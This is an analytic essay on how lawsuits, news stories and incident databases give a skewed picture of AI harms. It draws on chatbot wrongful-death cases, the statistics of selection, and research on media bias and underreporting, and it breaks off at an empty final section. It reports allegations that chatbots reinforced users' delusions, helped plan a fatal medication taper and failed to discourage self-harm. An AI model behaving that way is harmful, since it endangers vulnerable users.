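# How lawsuits and news coverage distort the evidence on AI harms

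## How an AI harm becomes a lawsuit, a news story and a data point

Most of what the public knows about harm from artificial intelligence (AI) comes from court complaints, news stories, and databases that people or software compile from those stories. An alleged harm that surfaces in any of these ways is a public case. Public cases are not a random sample of AI harms because of selection, which is any process that makes some harms more likely than others to become public. For example, a teenager's death reaches a court or a newspaper far more easily than a piece of bad tax advice does. Researchers and governments rely on public cases because they have nothing better. Few laws yet require companies to report AI harms, and even fewer let outsiders see the reports.

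The best-known of these cases involve people who died or lost touch with reality after heavily using chatbots, programs that exchange written messages with users.

### The chatbot lawsuits, 2024 to 2026

In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, whose app lets users talk with invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Hers was the first such suit to draw wide attention. The following year OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, became the main defendant. The parents of a 16-year-old boy sued it on 26 August 2025. On 6 November two legal groups, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed seven suits for six adults and a teenager. Four of the seven had died by suicide. Both dates appear in 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう (roughly, "Let's remember who did what"), a Japanese-language tracker of corporate conduct whose entry on the seven suits is based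 on an Associated Press story. In December the heirs of Suzanne Adams, 83, of Connecticut, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. According to Fortune (2025), they allege that ChatGPT intensified her son's "paranoid delusions" before he killed her and himself.

Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and mental health, according to a CNN report cited in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). In early February, a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate twelve of the lawsuits against OpenAI, according to *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026), by the legal news service MLex. MLex described all twelve as wrongful-death suits. But San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) has the broader heading "ChatGPT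 Product Liability Cases", and it lists the suit of Allan Brooks, who is alive and says that ChatGPT drew him into a delusion.

The largest group of lawsuits against OpenAI came from a single shooting. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded 27 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Seven suits against the company followed in April (Michigan Public, 2026), and 30 more at the start of September. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI should have alerted the police to the shooter's violent conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI disputes their account of its internal decisions, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). After the September filings, the company faced more than 50 suits over psychological harm, injury or death, according to Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (2026), and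 about 37 of them came from this shooting.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists 13 more complaints filed on 13 and 14 October: eight from state attorneys general, four from private individuals, and one proposed class action over children's data. The eight states filed separately but share counsel, and large passages of their complaints are identical. In another autumn case, parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping their daughter alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). By 1 December the coordinated California proceeding included 33 suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). That figure is lower than Harrison Dupré's because it covers only the coordinated cases and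 so leaves out suits such as the first Tumbler Ridge ones, which went to federal court.

None of these totals counts harmed people or even harmful events. One shooting led to dozens of lawsuits, and eight states produced largely the same text.

### Six filters between a harm and a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path from a harm to a database entry as a funnel with six filters. The harm must be detectable. Someone must recognise it as an AI failure (attribution). Someone must record it, and the record must survive. The record must reach a person who reports it, a database must pick up the report, and the report must fit that database's definition of an incident.

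One of the October suits can be traced through most of these stages. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Rabieh in Lebanon, died by suicide, and his father, Charbel, holds ChatGPT responsible. Detection was never in question, but attribution depended on the chat transcripts, which also served as the record. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, Charbel Habib says that "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a life well lived, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in only three of his son's sessions. If Mathias had deleted those chats, or if nobody had been able to open his account, his death would probably have stayed private, with no known link to AI.

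Lawyers made the case public by filing suit in San Francisco on 14 October. Two days later, Tech Justice Law (2026) issued a press release covering three suits, and its headline put the boy's death before the other plaintiffs' mental health harms. KQED and Focal News ran stories on the family on 1 December. Two San Francisco newsrooms would not ordinarily cover a death in Lebanon, and the most likely reason they did is that the suit was filed in their city.

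The alleged harm then enters a database only if a volunteer submits a news story about it or software finds one. The database's scope rules should rarely exclude it, since the main databases accept allegations without waiting for a verdict.

In the Tumbler Ridge case, the obstacle was connecting the harm to AI. The shooting was world news within hours, and would have been without any AI involvement. Harrison Dupré recounts that it became an AI case when *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had considered warning the police months before the shooting but had deactivated the shooter's account instead. Without a source inside the company, the connection might have been made much later or never.

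Mengesha and colleagues argue that a harm is most likely to be recorded when it is acute, dramatic, novel and clearly connected with AI, and when the victim is an individual English speaker who has money and can make themselves heard. One of their examples is a fatal self-driving car crash that a regulator investigates. They give a moderate chance to algorithmic bias that victims challenge in court. The least likely to be recorded is slow, diffuse harm to people with little access to the press, such as a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where English is not spoken. No single claimant can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has identified the pattern.

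Government lawsuits reduce this effect a little. The states' October complaints list suicide and violence, but also poor tax advice and damage to critical thinking, for which few private plaintiffs would find a lawyer.

The biases at successive filters multiply, so modest differences become large. Suppose a dramatic harm has a 90% chance of passing each of the six filters and a dull one has a 50% chance. The dramatic harm then reaches the database 53% of the time (0.9 to the sixth power) and the dull one 1.6% of the time (0.5 to the sixth). That makes the dramatic harm 34 times as likely to reach the database, though it is less than twice as likely to pass any single filter.

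### How the two main databases work

An incident database is a catalogue of reported AI harms. The two best known differ mainly in who, or what, does the sorting.

Human editors run the AI Incident Database. Under the rules in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), an incident requires a specific event, an identifiable AI system and an alleged harm or near miss. The editors link the system to the harm with a but-for test, meaning that the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI. The system need not be the sole or main cause. Each source becomes a "report", and all reports on one event belong to one "incident", so a later lawsuit or recall joins the existing entry. The Tumbler Ridge suits would therefore all belong to a single incident. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found 962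 incidents in the database in March 2025, drawn from 4,743 reports, with between one and 58 reports per incident.

Mengesha and colleagues report that the number of incidents had risen to 1,460 by mid-2026. They also found that 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions, or 84%. Most contributors submit incidents they happen to notice in articles rather than searching for them, so much of the record depends on what this small group reads.

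The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which is nearly all automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 news articles a day and clusters those that cover the same event. About 1,000 clusters a day touch on AI. One language model discards the clusters that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, as hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) or as unrelated. The models then classify the individual articles too, and the cluster receives the most common label. Another model writes a title and summary from three articles, and the system compares the summary with the ten most similar existing ones to merge duplicates.

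The monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to end up as a separate event. Lawsuits over chatbot deaths arrive months after the death, so coverage of them is likely to be counted separately. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They got 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general trend stories.

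### What a count leaves out

Duplicates are a nuisance that patient reading can fix. A harder problem would remain in a perfectly clean database, because the number of entries is a product of three quantities:

*recorded harms = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × chance that a harm enters the record*

Exposure is the number of people, conversations or miles in which the harm could have occurred. If the count of reported harms doubles in a year, chatbots may have become twice as dangerous, twice as many people may be using them, or newspapers may have started covering the subject. We can't tell which from the count alone. In Mengesha and colleagues' worked estimate for chatbots and self-harm, total harm rises while harm per conversation falls.

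The third quantity changes for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. In *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024) attribute a drop in reports to the AI Incident Database in 2022 to limited data collection, not a real decline in incidents. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, searched both databases for harms to workers and warns that their reliance on news risks over-representing some sectors, such as entertainment. The Hollywood strikes, for example, drew heavy coverage regardless of the sector's exposure to harm from AI, which the study did not measure. The OECD's own paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, treats the monitor's data as patterns of media coverage. Atherton and McGregor tell researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible figure for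 exposure.

Most people want to know the base rate, meaning how often a harm occurs in a stated population over a stated time. Its denominator is exposure. Mengesha and colleagues propose a template that requires an analyst to state every part of the rate: among these subjects, with this opportunity for harm, how many harmful events occur per period? For example, how many suicides occur per year among American teenagers who talk to a chatbot every week?

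Even a precise answer would not show that chatbots were to blame, since some teenagers who never use one also die by suicide. Lawyers distinguish general causation, which is whether a product can cause a type of harm, from specific causation, which is whether it did so in a particular case. Smoking causes lung cancer, but a given smoker's tumour may have another cause. The Habib family's claim raises both the general question of whether conversations with a chatbot can cause a suicide and the specific question of whether these conversations caused this one. An entry in an incident database answers neither question, because the editors' but-for test is a judgement about what a published source supports. Atherton and McGregor say that an incident title is not a finding of legal liability or technical causation.

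### The arithmetic of selection

A short formula gives the effect of selection on the mix of cases that people see. Let *s* be a type of harm's true share of all harms and *p* its chance of becoming public. Then, for harm type *i*,

*share of public cases = (sᵢ × pᵢ) ÷ (s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + … + sₙpₙ)*

The denominator is the sum of the same product over every type of harm. In an invented population of 1,000,000 harms, 1,000 are deaths and the rest are mild. A death has a 10% chance of publicity, and a mild harm has a 0.01% chance.

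| | Number | Share of all harms | Chance of publicity | Expected public cases | Share of public cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 100 | 50% |
| Mild harms | 999,000 | 99.9% | 0.01% | 100 (99.9) | 50% |

In this example, deaths are one in a thousand harms but about half of public cases, because a death is 1,000 times as likely as a mild harm to become public. Only the ratio between those two chances matters for this result. If mild harms were ten times as likely to become public, at 0.1%, deaths would fall to about 9% of public cases, even though the harms themselves had not changed. The chances also change over time. Other families and lawyers learn from a first lawsuit what to look for, which makes later cases more likely to become public. Press coverage may then become less likely as the novelty wears off. By June 2026, Washenko (2026) was reporting a new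 suit under a headline that began "Another parent".

Someone who knew only the 200 public cases in the example would overestimate the share of deaths by a factor of 500, yet would have heard of only one death in ten. Selection can make a harm look both far too typical and far too rare. Estimating the true number from public cases requires knowing how likely cases are to become public, and the cases themselves don't contain that information. We would expect a hundred public deaths if 100 people died and every death became public, but also if 10,000 died and 1% of the deaths did.

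## The view that public cases exaggerate the danger

One view is that public cases make AI look more dangerous than it is. According to this argument, journalists look for events that are new and severe, with someone to blame, such as a teenager's suicide after months of talking to a chatbot. Readers can't look up how often this happens, so they judge by how easily examples come to mind, a mental shortcut that psychologists call the availability heuristic. Because those examples come from the news, readers conclude that chatbots often kill people, even though memorable stories don't show how common such deaths are.

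Carlbring and Andersson (2025), two psychologists at Swedish universities, apply part of this argument to AI psychosis, a descriptive label (not a diagnosis) for psychotic symptoms that appear or worsen with chatbot use. In *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, they point out that people with psychosis have always built delusions out of the media around them. Earlier patients, for example, believed that the radio or television was sending them personal messages. Carlbring and Andersson therefore call AI psychosis "a contemporary presentation of familiar psychopathology". If they are right, some of what newspapers present as a new illness is a familiar one in which the delusions now involve chatbots.

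Carlbring and Andersson also concede that chatbots may change the risk, and they never say that the harm is rare. Unlike books and films, chatbots reply to their users. They also tend to agree with them and can end up reinforcing a delusion, which clinicians are trained not to do.

Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, come closer to arguing that public cases exaggerate the danger. They reviewed 71 news articles and concluded that severe psychiatric outcomes linked to chatbots "appear rare" but are "socially amplified through media reporting". Neither paper tested whether the coverage misleads anyone. The best evidence that it might mislead people comes from research on other risks, some of it nearly fifty years old.

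### Which deaths make the news

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) counted the deaths from 41 causes that the daily newspaper of Eugene, Oregon, reported on 184 days in 1975. The newspaper reported no deaths from 19 of these causes, including diabetes and breast cancer. Suicide killed more Americans than homicide did, but the newspaper reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides.

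Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic, two of the same researchers, published a fuller analysis of newspaper coverage in 1979. Their main result, according to a passage quoted in *Charting Death*, a later project on the same question, was that newspapers ran about three times as many articles on homicide as on all diseases together, and the homicide articles were more than twice as long. The passage also puts deaths from disease at almost 1,000 times those from homicide. That figure is probably a mistake, since the death rates in the 1978 paper give a ratio of about 92, but even at the lower ratio the coverage was far out of proportion to the deaths.

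Newer studies find the same pattern. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared American deaths from 15 causes in 2023 with coverage in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer made up 56% of the deaths but got 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism got more than half of the coverage, although terrorism killed 16 people that year. The three outlets differ politically but covered these causes very similarly, which suggests the skew has little to do with ideology.

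Isch's *Death in the news* covers a longer period, from 1999 to 2020, and 14 risks. It draws on 823,406 articles, according to CSSLab's *Mortality risks blog*. There was one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease and one for every three homicides, while each death from terrorism got 36 articles. Isch also found that coverage of a risk barely rises when the risk does. Changes in the number of deaths accounted for about 2% of the changes in coverage. A surge in stories about AI harms therefore may not mean that the harms have increased as much.

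Novelty also strongly affects how much coverage a danger gets. *Misrepresentation of health risks by mass media* (Bomlitz and Brezis, 2008) found that SARS and bioterrorism killed fewer than a dozen people in 2003 but generated over 100,000 media reports, far more than smoking and physical inactivity, which killed nearly a million Americans. Reporting on AI has followed novelty too. In the AI Incident Database, Chen and colleagues saw attention move from robots to the social effects of algorithms, and then to chatbots and image generators after ChatGPT came out.

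But deaths so far are a poor measure of how much attention a new hazard deserves, because most of the deaths may come later. The coverage of SARS looks more reasonable now that a related coronavirus has killed millions of people since 2020. Our World in Data doesn't think coverage should match the death statistics either, but it objects that readers mistake the amount of coverage for a measure of how many people die.

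Lichtenstein and colleagues asked participants to estimate how many people die from various causes. Participants tended to overestimate the causes that an Oregon newspaper covered heavily, relative to other causes of similar frequency (the correlation was a little under 0.6). Explaining the bias to people beforehand did not help them avoid it. Still, their average estimates rose and fell with the true figures, with a correlation of about 0.9 on a logarithmic scale. They had relatives who had died of heart disease, and they had heard official statistics all their lives. Hardly anyone has comparable knowledge of chatbot harms, so news coverage could distort beliefs about AI more than it distorted the participants' beliefs about causes of death.

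### Which verdicts make the news

Many AI cases reach the public through the courts, and researchers have measured the skew there as well. In 1996 Daniel Bailis and Robert MacCoun published a study of how five American news and business magazines had covered injury lawsuits from 1980 to 1990. MacCoun (2005), in *Media Reporting of Jury Verdicts*, sets their results beside court statistics:

| | In the magazines | In court records |
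|---|---|---|
| Share of cases about products | 49% | 4% of suits filed |
| Share of cases about car accidents | 2% | 60% of suits filed |
| Trials won by the plaintiff | 85% | 27% to 55% |
| Mean award | $5.86 million | $408,000 |
| Median award | $1.75 million | $51,000 |

The median award in the magazines was 34 times the real one. Part of that gap comes from the choice of cases, because product suits bring larger awards than car accident suits do. But the magazines' median was still about seven times the real median for product cases alone, which was $260,000.

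Garber and Bower (1999), in *Newspaper Coverage of Automotive Product Liability Verdicts*, compiled a list of verdicts in suits against carmakers, mostly from a specialist newsletter for lawyers, and then searched several dozen newspapers for each one. They found articles about 9 of the 259 verdicts for the manufacturer (3%) and 38 of the 92 verdicts for the plaintiff (41%). Of the 16 plaintiff verdicts that included punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant, 10 were covered. A larger award, an earlier recall for a related defect, and a death each made coverage more likely, but burns and paralysis made no clear difference.

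These rates are enough to badly distort the picture readers get. Garber and Bower cite California vehicle cases in which plaintiffs won about 37% of trials. If newspapers covered 41% of those wins and 3% of the losses, plaintiffs would win about 87% of the trials that readers heard about. That is close to the 85% in the magazines, though the two studies covered different kinds of cases and the match may be partly coincidence.

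Many academics have taken such figures as proof that corporate media want to discredit juries. MacCoun was once inclined to agree but came to prefer a simpler explanation, which is that journalists pick interesting cases, and extreme cases are interesting. An award can't fall below zero but has no upper limit, so all the extreme awards are large, and only plaintiffs win them. This is enough to fill the news with huge plaintiff victories, whatever an editor's politics. He adds that the distortion may hurt the companies supposed to benefit from it, since people who overestimate what juries award have more reason to sue.

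The explanation applies fairly well to chatbots. A conversation that ends in a death is newsworthy, like a $50 million award, while one that goes slightly wrong is no more newsworthy than a $5,000 award.

### Availability cascades

The research so far describes a one-way flow from events to news to readers. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) adds a feedback loop in which people treat other people's expressions of alarm as evidence. The investor Marc Andreessen, in *Availability Cascades*, calls this the most important idea he has come across in twenty years.

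A cascade usually starts with a striking event, such as the suicide of a boy who had been confiding in a chatbot. The story is easy to remember, so the danger seems greater. Parents who know little about chatbots then see that other parents are worried and treat the worry as evidence of danger. Kuran and Sunstein call this an informational cascade and stress that it is not irrational, since people who know little often do well to learn from others. Some parents have doubts but keep quiet because they don't want to seem indifferent to a child's death, which creates a reputational cascade. Each new expression of worry reminds people of the story and makes the danger seem greater still, while the doubters' silence makes agreement look wider than it is. Eventually legislators and regulators respond to the belief, whether or not it is true.

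Some people try to start cascades. Kuran and Sunstein call them availability entrepreneurs and say they can work anywhere, including government, the media, charities and business. Environmental groups drew attention to Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built on buried chemical waste, to argue for tighter regulation. Corporations publicised enormous punitive awards to build support for limits on lawsuits. A law firm that issues a press release about a child's death would fit the description, as would an AI company that publicised the silliest claim against it.

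Kuran and Sunstein's main examples of costly mistakes include Love Canal and the scares over Alar (a chemical sprayed on apples) and the 1996 crash of TWA Flight 800. People who think fears about AI are exaggerated can use the theory to explain how that could happen without anybody lying.

Kuran and Sunstein's theory of availability cascades can't show that public cases have exaggerated the danger of AI. Their list of cascades includes the struggle for black civil rights and the campaign against smoking, which does kill people on a vast scale. They also say that such campaigns often do good by forcing attention onto neglected problems. Because cascades spread true beliefs as well as false ones, finding one around chatbot deaths would show how the belief spread, but not whether it was correct.

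### News reports of psychiatric harm from chatbots

The review by Chung and colleagues is the most direct evidence on how the press covers these harms. They searched Google News for articles about a specific person whose mental health had reportedly deteriorated around the time of using a chatbot. Of the 214 articles they screened, 71 qualified, and these described 36 separate cases. All 71 appeared between 16 September 2025 and 19 January 2026, and 48 came from American outlets. ChatGPT featured in 51 articles. Character.AI featured in 10, all about minors.

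Two coders recorded what each article contained. Many entries were incomplete, so the totals vary:

| Feature | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome was a death by suicide | 35 of 61 | 57% |
| Outcome was a psychiatric hospitalisation | 12 of 61 | 20% |
| Outcome was fatal, in articles about minors | 19 of 21 | 90% |
| Outcome was fatal, in articles about adults aged 18 to 64 | 17 of 35 | 49% |
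| Evidence was chat logs or screenshots | 34 of 61 | 56% |
| Evidence was family testimony | 8 of 61 | 13% |
| Evidence was a lawsuit or complaint | 7 of 61 | 11% |
| Evidence was a police or medical document | 1 of 61 | 2% |
| Causal wording was "alleged" | 33 of 61 | 54% |
| Causal wording was "contributed to" | 14 of 61 | 23% |
| Causal wording was "caused" | 5 of 61 | 8% |
| Article mentioned a lawsuit | 42 of 45 | 93% |
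| Article included a call for regulation | 51 of 60 | 85% |

Much of this fits the view that coverage exaggerates the danger. The articles focused on deaths, especially of young people, and the coders classed 29 of the 71 headlines as alarmist. Only four articles mentioned an alternative explanation for what happened, and more than half gave no information about the person's psychiatric history. Calls for regulation were common, which matches Isch's finding that articles on sensational risks tend to discuss policy, while those on chronic diseases tend to discuss what individuals can do.

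Chung and colleagues predicted that many articles would use causal language stronger than their evidence supported, but "alleged" was by far the most common term and "caused" was rare. Even so, 45 of 61 articles attributed the harm mainly to the behaviour of the AI system.

Nearly all of the percentages count articles, not people. The paper's abstract describes the 35 suicide reports as "35/61 cases", but there were only 36 cases, and a death that ten newspapers covered counts ten times. If 12 of the 36 cases were suicides with three articles each, and the other 24 cases had 35 articles between them, suicides would be a third of the cases but about half of the articles. The contrast between minors and adults has the same problem. A few widely reported teenage deaths could account for most of the 19 articles about minors' deaths, so the contrast doesn't show whether chatbots are more dangerous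 for teenagers.

The 93% figure for lawsuits leaves out 26 articles with no entry for legal action. If none of those mentioned a lawsuit, the true share would be 59%.

The search also favoured severe cases. Its terms included "suicide", "psychosis", "hospitalization" and "crisis", so an article about someone who only slept badly or neglected their friends was unlikely to appear. Although the search went back to November 2022, it returned nothing from before September 2025, so the first coverage of Megan Garcia's 2024 lawsuit is missing. Garber and Bower could measure how newspapers choose which verdicts to cover because they had a list of verdicts that didn't come from newspapers. Chung and colleagues had no such list of chatbot harms, so their review can describe the coverage but can't measure how far it departs from reality.

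### Why skewed coverage does not mean a small harm

This research supports the claim that public cases are a poor guide to the typical AI harm, but the further claim that the true number of serious harms is small does not follow.

The number of deaths the Eugene newspaper reported from each cause didn't show which causes were rare. Over the 184 days, it reported 36 deaths from tornadoes and 29 from suicide. Someone counting the reports would have thought the two about equally common, but suicide killed about 270 times as many Americans. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that the 36 were all the tornado deaths in the country on those dates. The 29 suicides were a tiny fraction of roughly 12,000. Heavy coverage doesn't imply rarity either. The paper reported more deaths from motor accidents than from homicide, and motor accidents were one of the country's main causes of death.

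Correcting for the skew also doesn't remove any deaths. In the invented population of a million harms described earlier, the correction lowered the share of cases that were deaths from half to one in a thousand, but raised the number of deaths from 100 to 1,000. A public case might still drop out of the count if AI turned out not to have caused the harm, but media research can't establish whether it did.

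Chung and colleagues' data do not support their remark that severe outcomes "appear rare." They acknowledge that they had no figure for the number of chatbot users and that many events may have gone unreported. Researchers could show that newspapers exaggerate homicide because death certificates provided an independent count, and court records did the same for jury awards. Showing that the news exaggerates the number of deaths linked to chatbots would require a comparable count.

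## The view that public cases are a small part of the harm

The opposite view is that most of the harm never appears in a lawsuit or a news story. A man who stops taking his medication after a chatbot agrees with his doubts about it may never connect his relapse with the conversation. Even if he does, he may tell only his sister, or look for a lawyer and not find one who wants the case.

Researchers who work with incident data tend to favor this view. Mengesha and colleagues write that databases built from news hold only a fraction of AI harms. They treat a count from such a database as a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, even if it includes duplicates. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) discuss two opposing biases in the AI Incident Database. Growing interest in AI brings in more reports, but each failure becomes less newsworthy as the technology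 becomes routine. Trout and colleagues "suspect underreporting heavily dominates", but they don't measure it. The lead author's employer insures AI, so it has a commercial reason to believe in hidden risks.

Better evidence comes from fields where researchers could count the harms without waiting for anyone to complain.

### Malpractice claims and hospital records

Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) took a random sample of 31,429 patients treated in New York hospitals in 1984. Reviewers read the medical records and judged which patients had been injured by negligent care. The researchers then searched the state's malpractice claims for the same patients. Of the 280 patients with negligent injuries, eight had filed a claim. After weighting the sample to represent the whole state, the researchers estimated that 1.53% of negligent injuries led to a claim, or about one in 65.

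The researchers estimated that New York had 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 claims, a ratio of 7.6 to 1. That ratio makes negligent injuries look much more likely to lead to a claim than they were, because most claims came from patients who, in the reviewers' judgement, had not suffered a negligent injury. Of the 51 claims in the sample, the reviewers found no evidence of any medical injury in 26, according to *Harvard Study Continues to Distort Healthcare Quality Debate*, a critique by The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer.

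The raw counts, if each claim stands for one patient, show how claims can miss nearly all the negligent injuries and still consist mostly of something else:

| | Claimed | Did not claim |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent injury | 8 | 272 |
| No negligent injury | 43 | about 30,450 |

Patients with a negligent injury were about 20 times as likely to claim as other patients (2.9% against 0.14%). But the other patients outnumbered them by more than 100 to one, so 43 of them still claimed.

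Chatbots could produce the same pattern. Hundreds of millions of people use them, and some will have a mental health crisis for unrelated reasons. If a few of their families blame the chatbot, mistaken claims could outnumber correct ones while most of the people whom chatbots harmed stay silent.

A later study, *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2006), found a much higher share of well-founded claims. Doctors reviewed 1,452 closed claims from five insurers. About 3% involved no verifiable injury and 37% involved no medical error, which leaves roughly 60% with an injury due to error. In the New York sample, only about 16% of claims matched a negligent injury. Part of the gap is probably because Studdert's reviewers had the insurers' files, including whatever the dispute had brought to light, while the New York reviewers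 worked from hospital records. The studies also applied slightly different standards (error in the later study, negligence in the New York one).

The claims without an error did not look like opportunism. Studdert and colleagues expected lawyers chasing money to pick borderline cases with severe injuries, but these claims were neither borderline nor about severe injuries. The researchers suggest that patients and their lawyers often can't tell what went wrong until a claim forces an investigation. A family that has the chat transcripts but doesn't know how the company tested its model is in much the same position.

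Studdert and colleagues started from claims, so their data could show how many claims were mistaken but not how many injured patients never claimed. Localio and colleagues could measure how many never claimed because they started from patients. An incident database has the same limitation as Studdert's data.

### Fraud victims and drug side effects

Few people sue, perhaps because suing is slow and stressful, but most don't make an official complaint either, even though that takes little effort. Anderson's *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (2021) used surveys sponsored by the US Federal Trade Commission in 2005, 2011 and 2017. About 45% of fraud victims complained to someone other than family and friends, most often the seller or manufacturer (30%). Only 4.8% complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a private body that handles consumer complaints.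 If chatbot users behave similarly, the companies hear about far more problems than the public does.

The complaint rate depended heavily on the type of fraud. About 20% of people cheated by debt-relief schemes complained to an agency or a bureau, compared with under 1% of those who bought fraudulent weight-loss products. This is probably because people can see that they still owe the money, whereas a dieter who fails to lose weight may blame the diet or their own willpower. Bad advice from a chatbot is often more like the weight-loss product, because the outcome could have many other causes.

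Overall complaint rates barely changed across the three surveys. When this rate is steady, a rise in complaints is decent evidence of a rise in harm, even though complaints cover only a small part of the harm. The reporting rate for AI harms is unlikely to be steady yet, because so much of the publicity about them is recent.

Drug regulators depend on spontaneous reports of suspected side effects, which patients, clinicians, companies or lawyers submit outside any study. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a systematic review, compared these reports with the reactions that researchers found through intensive data collection. Across 37 studies from 12 countries, a median of 94% of reactions went unreported, according to *Why are there deadly drugs?*. Baroukhian, Seiffert-Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of link between COVID-19 adjacent spike in hydroxychloroquine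 use*, similarly estimate that about 6% of adverse events appear in systems like the US regulator's. They add that the share varies with the type of event and that publicity may raise it.

Doctors don't always report even the worst drug reactions. Over six years, Canada had 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away, and the national monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of them. But at one Australian centre, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* gives both figures. Whether a severe reaction is reported seems to depend a good deal on the habits of the people who would have to file the report.

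### Which cases a lawyer can afford to take

Injury lawyers in the United States usually work for a contingency fee, which is a share of whatever the client receives. If the client gets nothing, so does the lawyer, who has meanwhile put in the hours and often paid for the experts. A case therefore makes financial sense only if

*fee share × chance of payment × size of payment > cost of bringing the case*

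Studdert and colleagues assumed that lawyers charge a standard fee of 35%. In their study, patients received money in 56% of claims, and the average payment was $485,348 in 2004 dollars. A lawyer could therefore expect about $95,000 from an average claim. Defending a claim cost $52,521 on average, and if bringing one cost the same, the lawyer could expect a profit of more than $42,000. With a payment of $20,000 and the same odds, the expected fee would be under $4,000, and the lawyer would lose more than $48,000. The lawyer would break even with a payment of about $268,000.

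The claims in their sample seem to result from such a calculation. The patient had died or suffered a significant or major disability in 80% of them, and only 4% were for purely psychological or emotional injury.

Many AI harms never lead to a lawsuit because the damages are too small. A wrong answer about tax might cost someone $600, and a month of anxious late-night conversations might make someone lose sleep but no wages. A class action can combine many small claims, but it works best when everyone's experience was similar, and chatbot conversations differ from person to person. State attorneys general don't need a large payment to justify a suit, so they can include such harms, as they did in October. People can also sue over psychological injury without a death, as Allan Brooks did over his delusion, but his case is unusual.

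In other cases, the victim may have suffered badly and have excellent evidence, but have nobody worth suing. OpenAI and Google can pay large damages, but an anonymous scammer who clones a voice usually can't be found, let alone made to pay. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, examined 499 reported incidents, many of which involved people using AI to harm others. Where the researchers could identify the tool behind fake nude images, it was built on an open-source model such as Stable Diffusion, which people can run without the developer's involvement.

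The remaining obstacle to a lawsuit is proof. A job applicant rejected by screening software may never learn that software was involved. A user who deletes their chats destroys the best evidence, and one with a long psychiatric history gives the defence another explanation for what happened. Businesses can also be unaware of harm. Trout and colleagues note that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, often fail silently, appearing to work normally while producing plausible but wrong results. A firm whose agent has been misrecording invoices for months may not know it has anything to sue over.

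Because lawyers select cases this way, the number of lawsuits can change when the harm doesn't. Trout and colleagues counted 173 suits, including copyright disputes, filed over generative or other advanced AI from 2023 to 2025. They warn that filing rates reflect the legal market's response to AI as much as the underlying harm. Other lawyers can infer from settlements like Character.AI and Google's that similar cases can pay, even when the amounts stay sealed.

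### Harms without a date

Some harms have no single event for a journalist to report. For example, a person may gradually lose the ability to write their own letters over several years of using a chatbot. Li and colleagues drew on the AI Incident Database and a similar catalogue called AIAAIC. Both define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC also requires it to be sudden. As a result, harms that build up over months or years rarely appear in either. Li and colleagues mention psychological addiction, isolation and the decline of critical thinking.

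These omissions may also distort the picture of who gets hurt. Most of the incidents that Li and colleagues studied harmed people who were not using the AI, such as the subjects of faked images. But they point out that the slow harms may fall largely on users.

Users may also have reasons to keep quiet. Li and colleagues suspect that people often hide unauthorised AI use at school and at work, so it rarely gets reported even if it is common. For example, a trainee who breaks the firm's rules by having a chatbot write every memo is unlikely to report that they never learned to write one.

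Harms outside the English-speaking world are hard to see for a different reason. Mengesha and colleagues use an estimate that only about 18% of ChatGPT's users are in the United States. Yet about two-thirds of the articles Chung and colleagues found, using English search terms, came from American outlets. The shortage of cases from elsewhere probably reflects where reporters and lawyers work more than where chatbots do harm.

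### Why no multiplier carries over to AI

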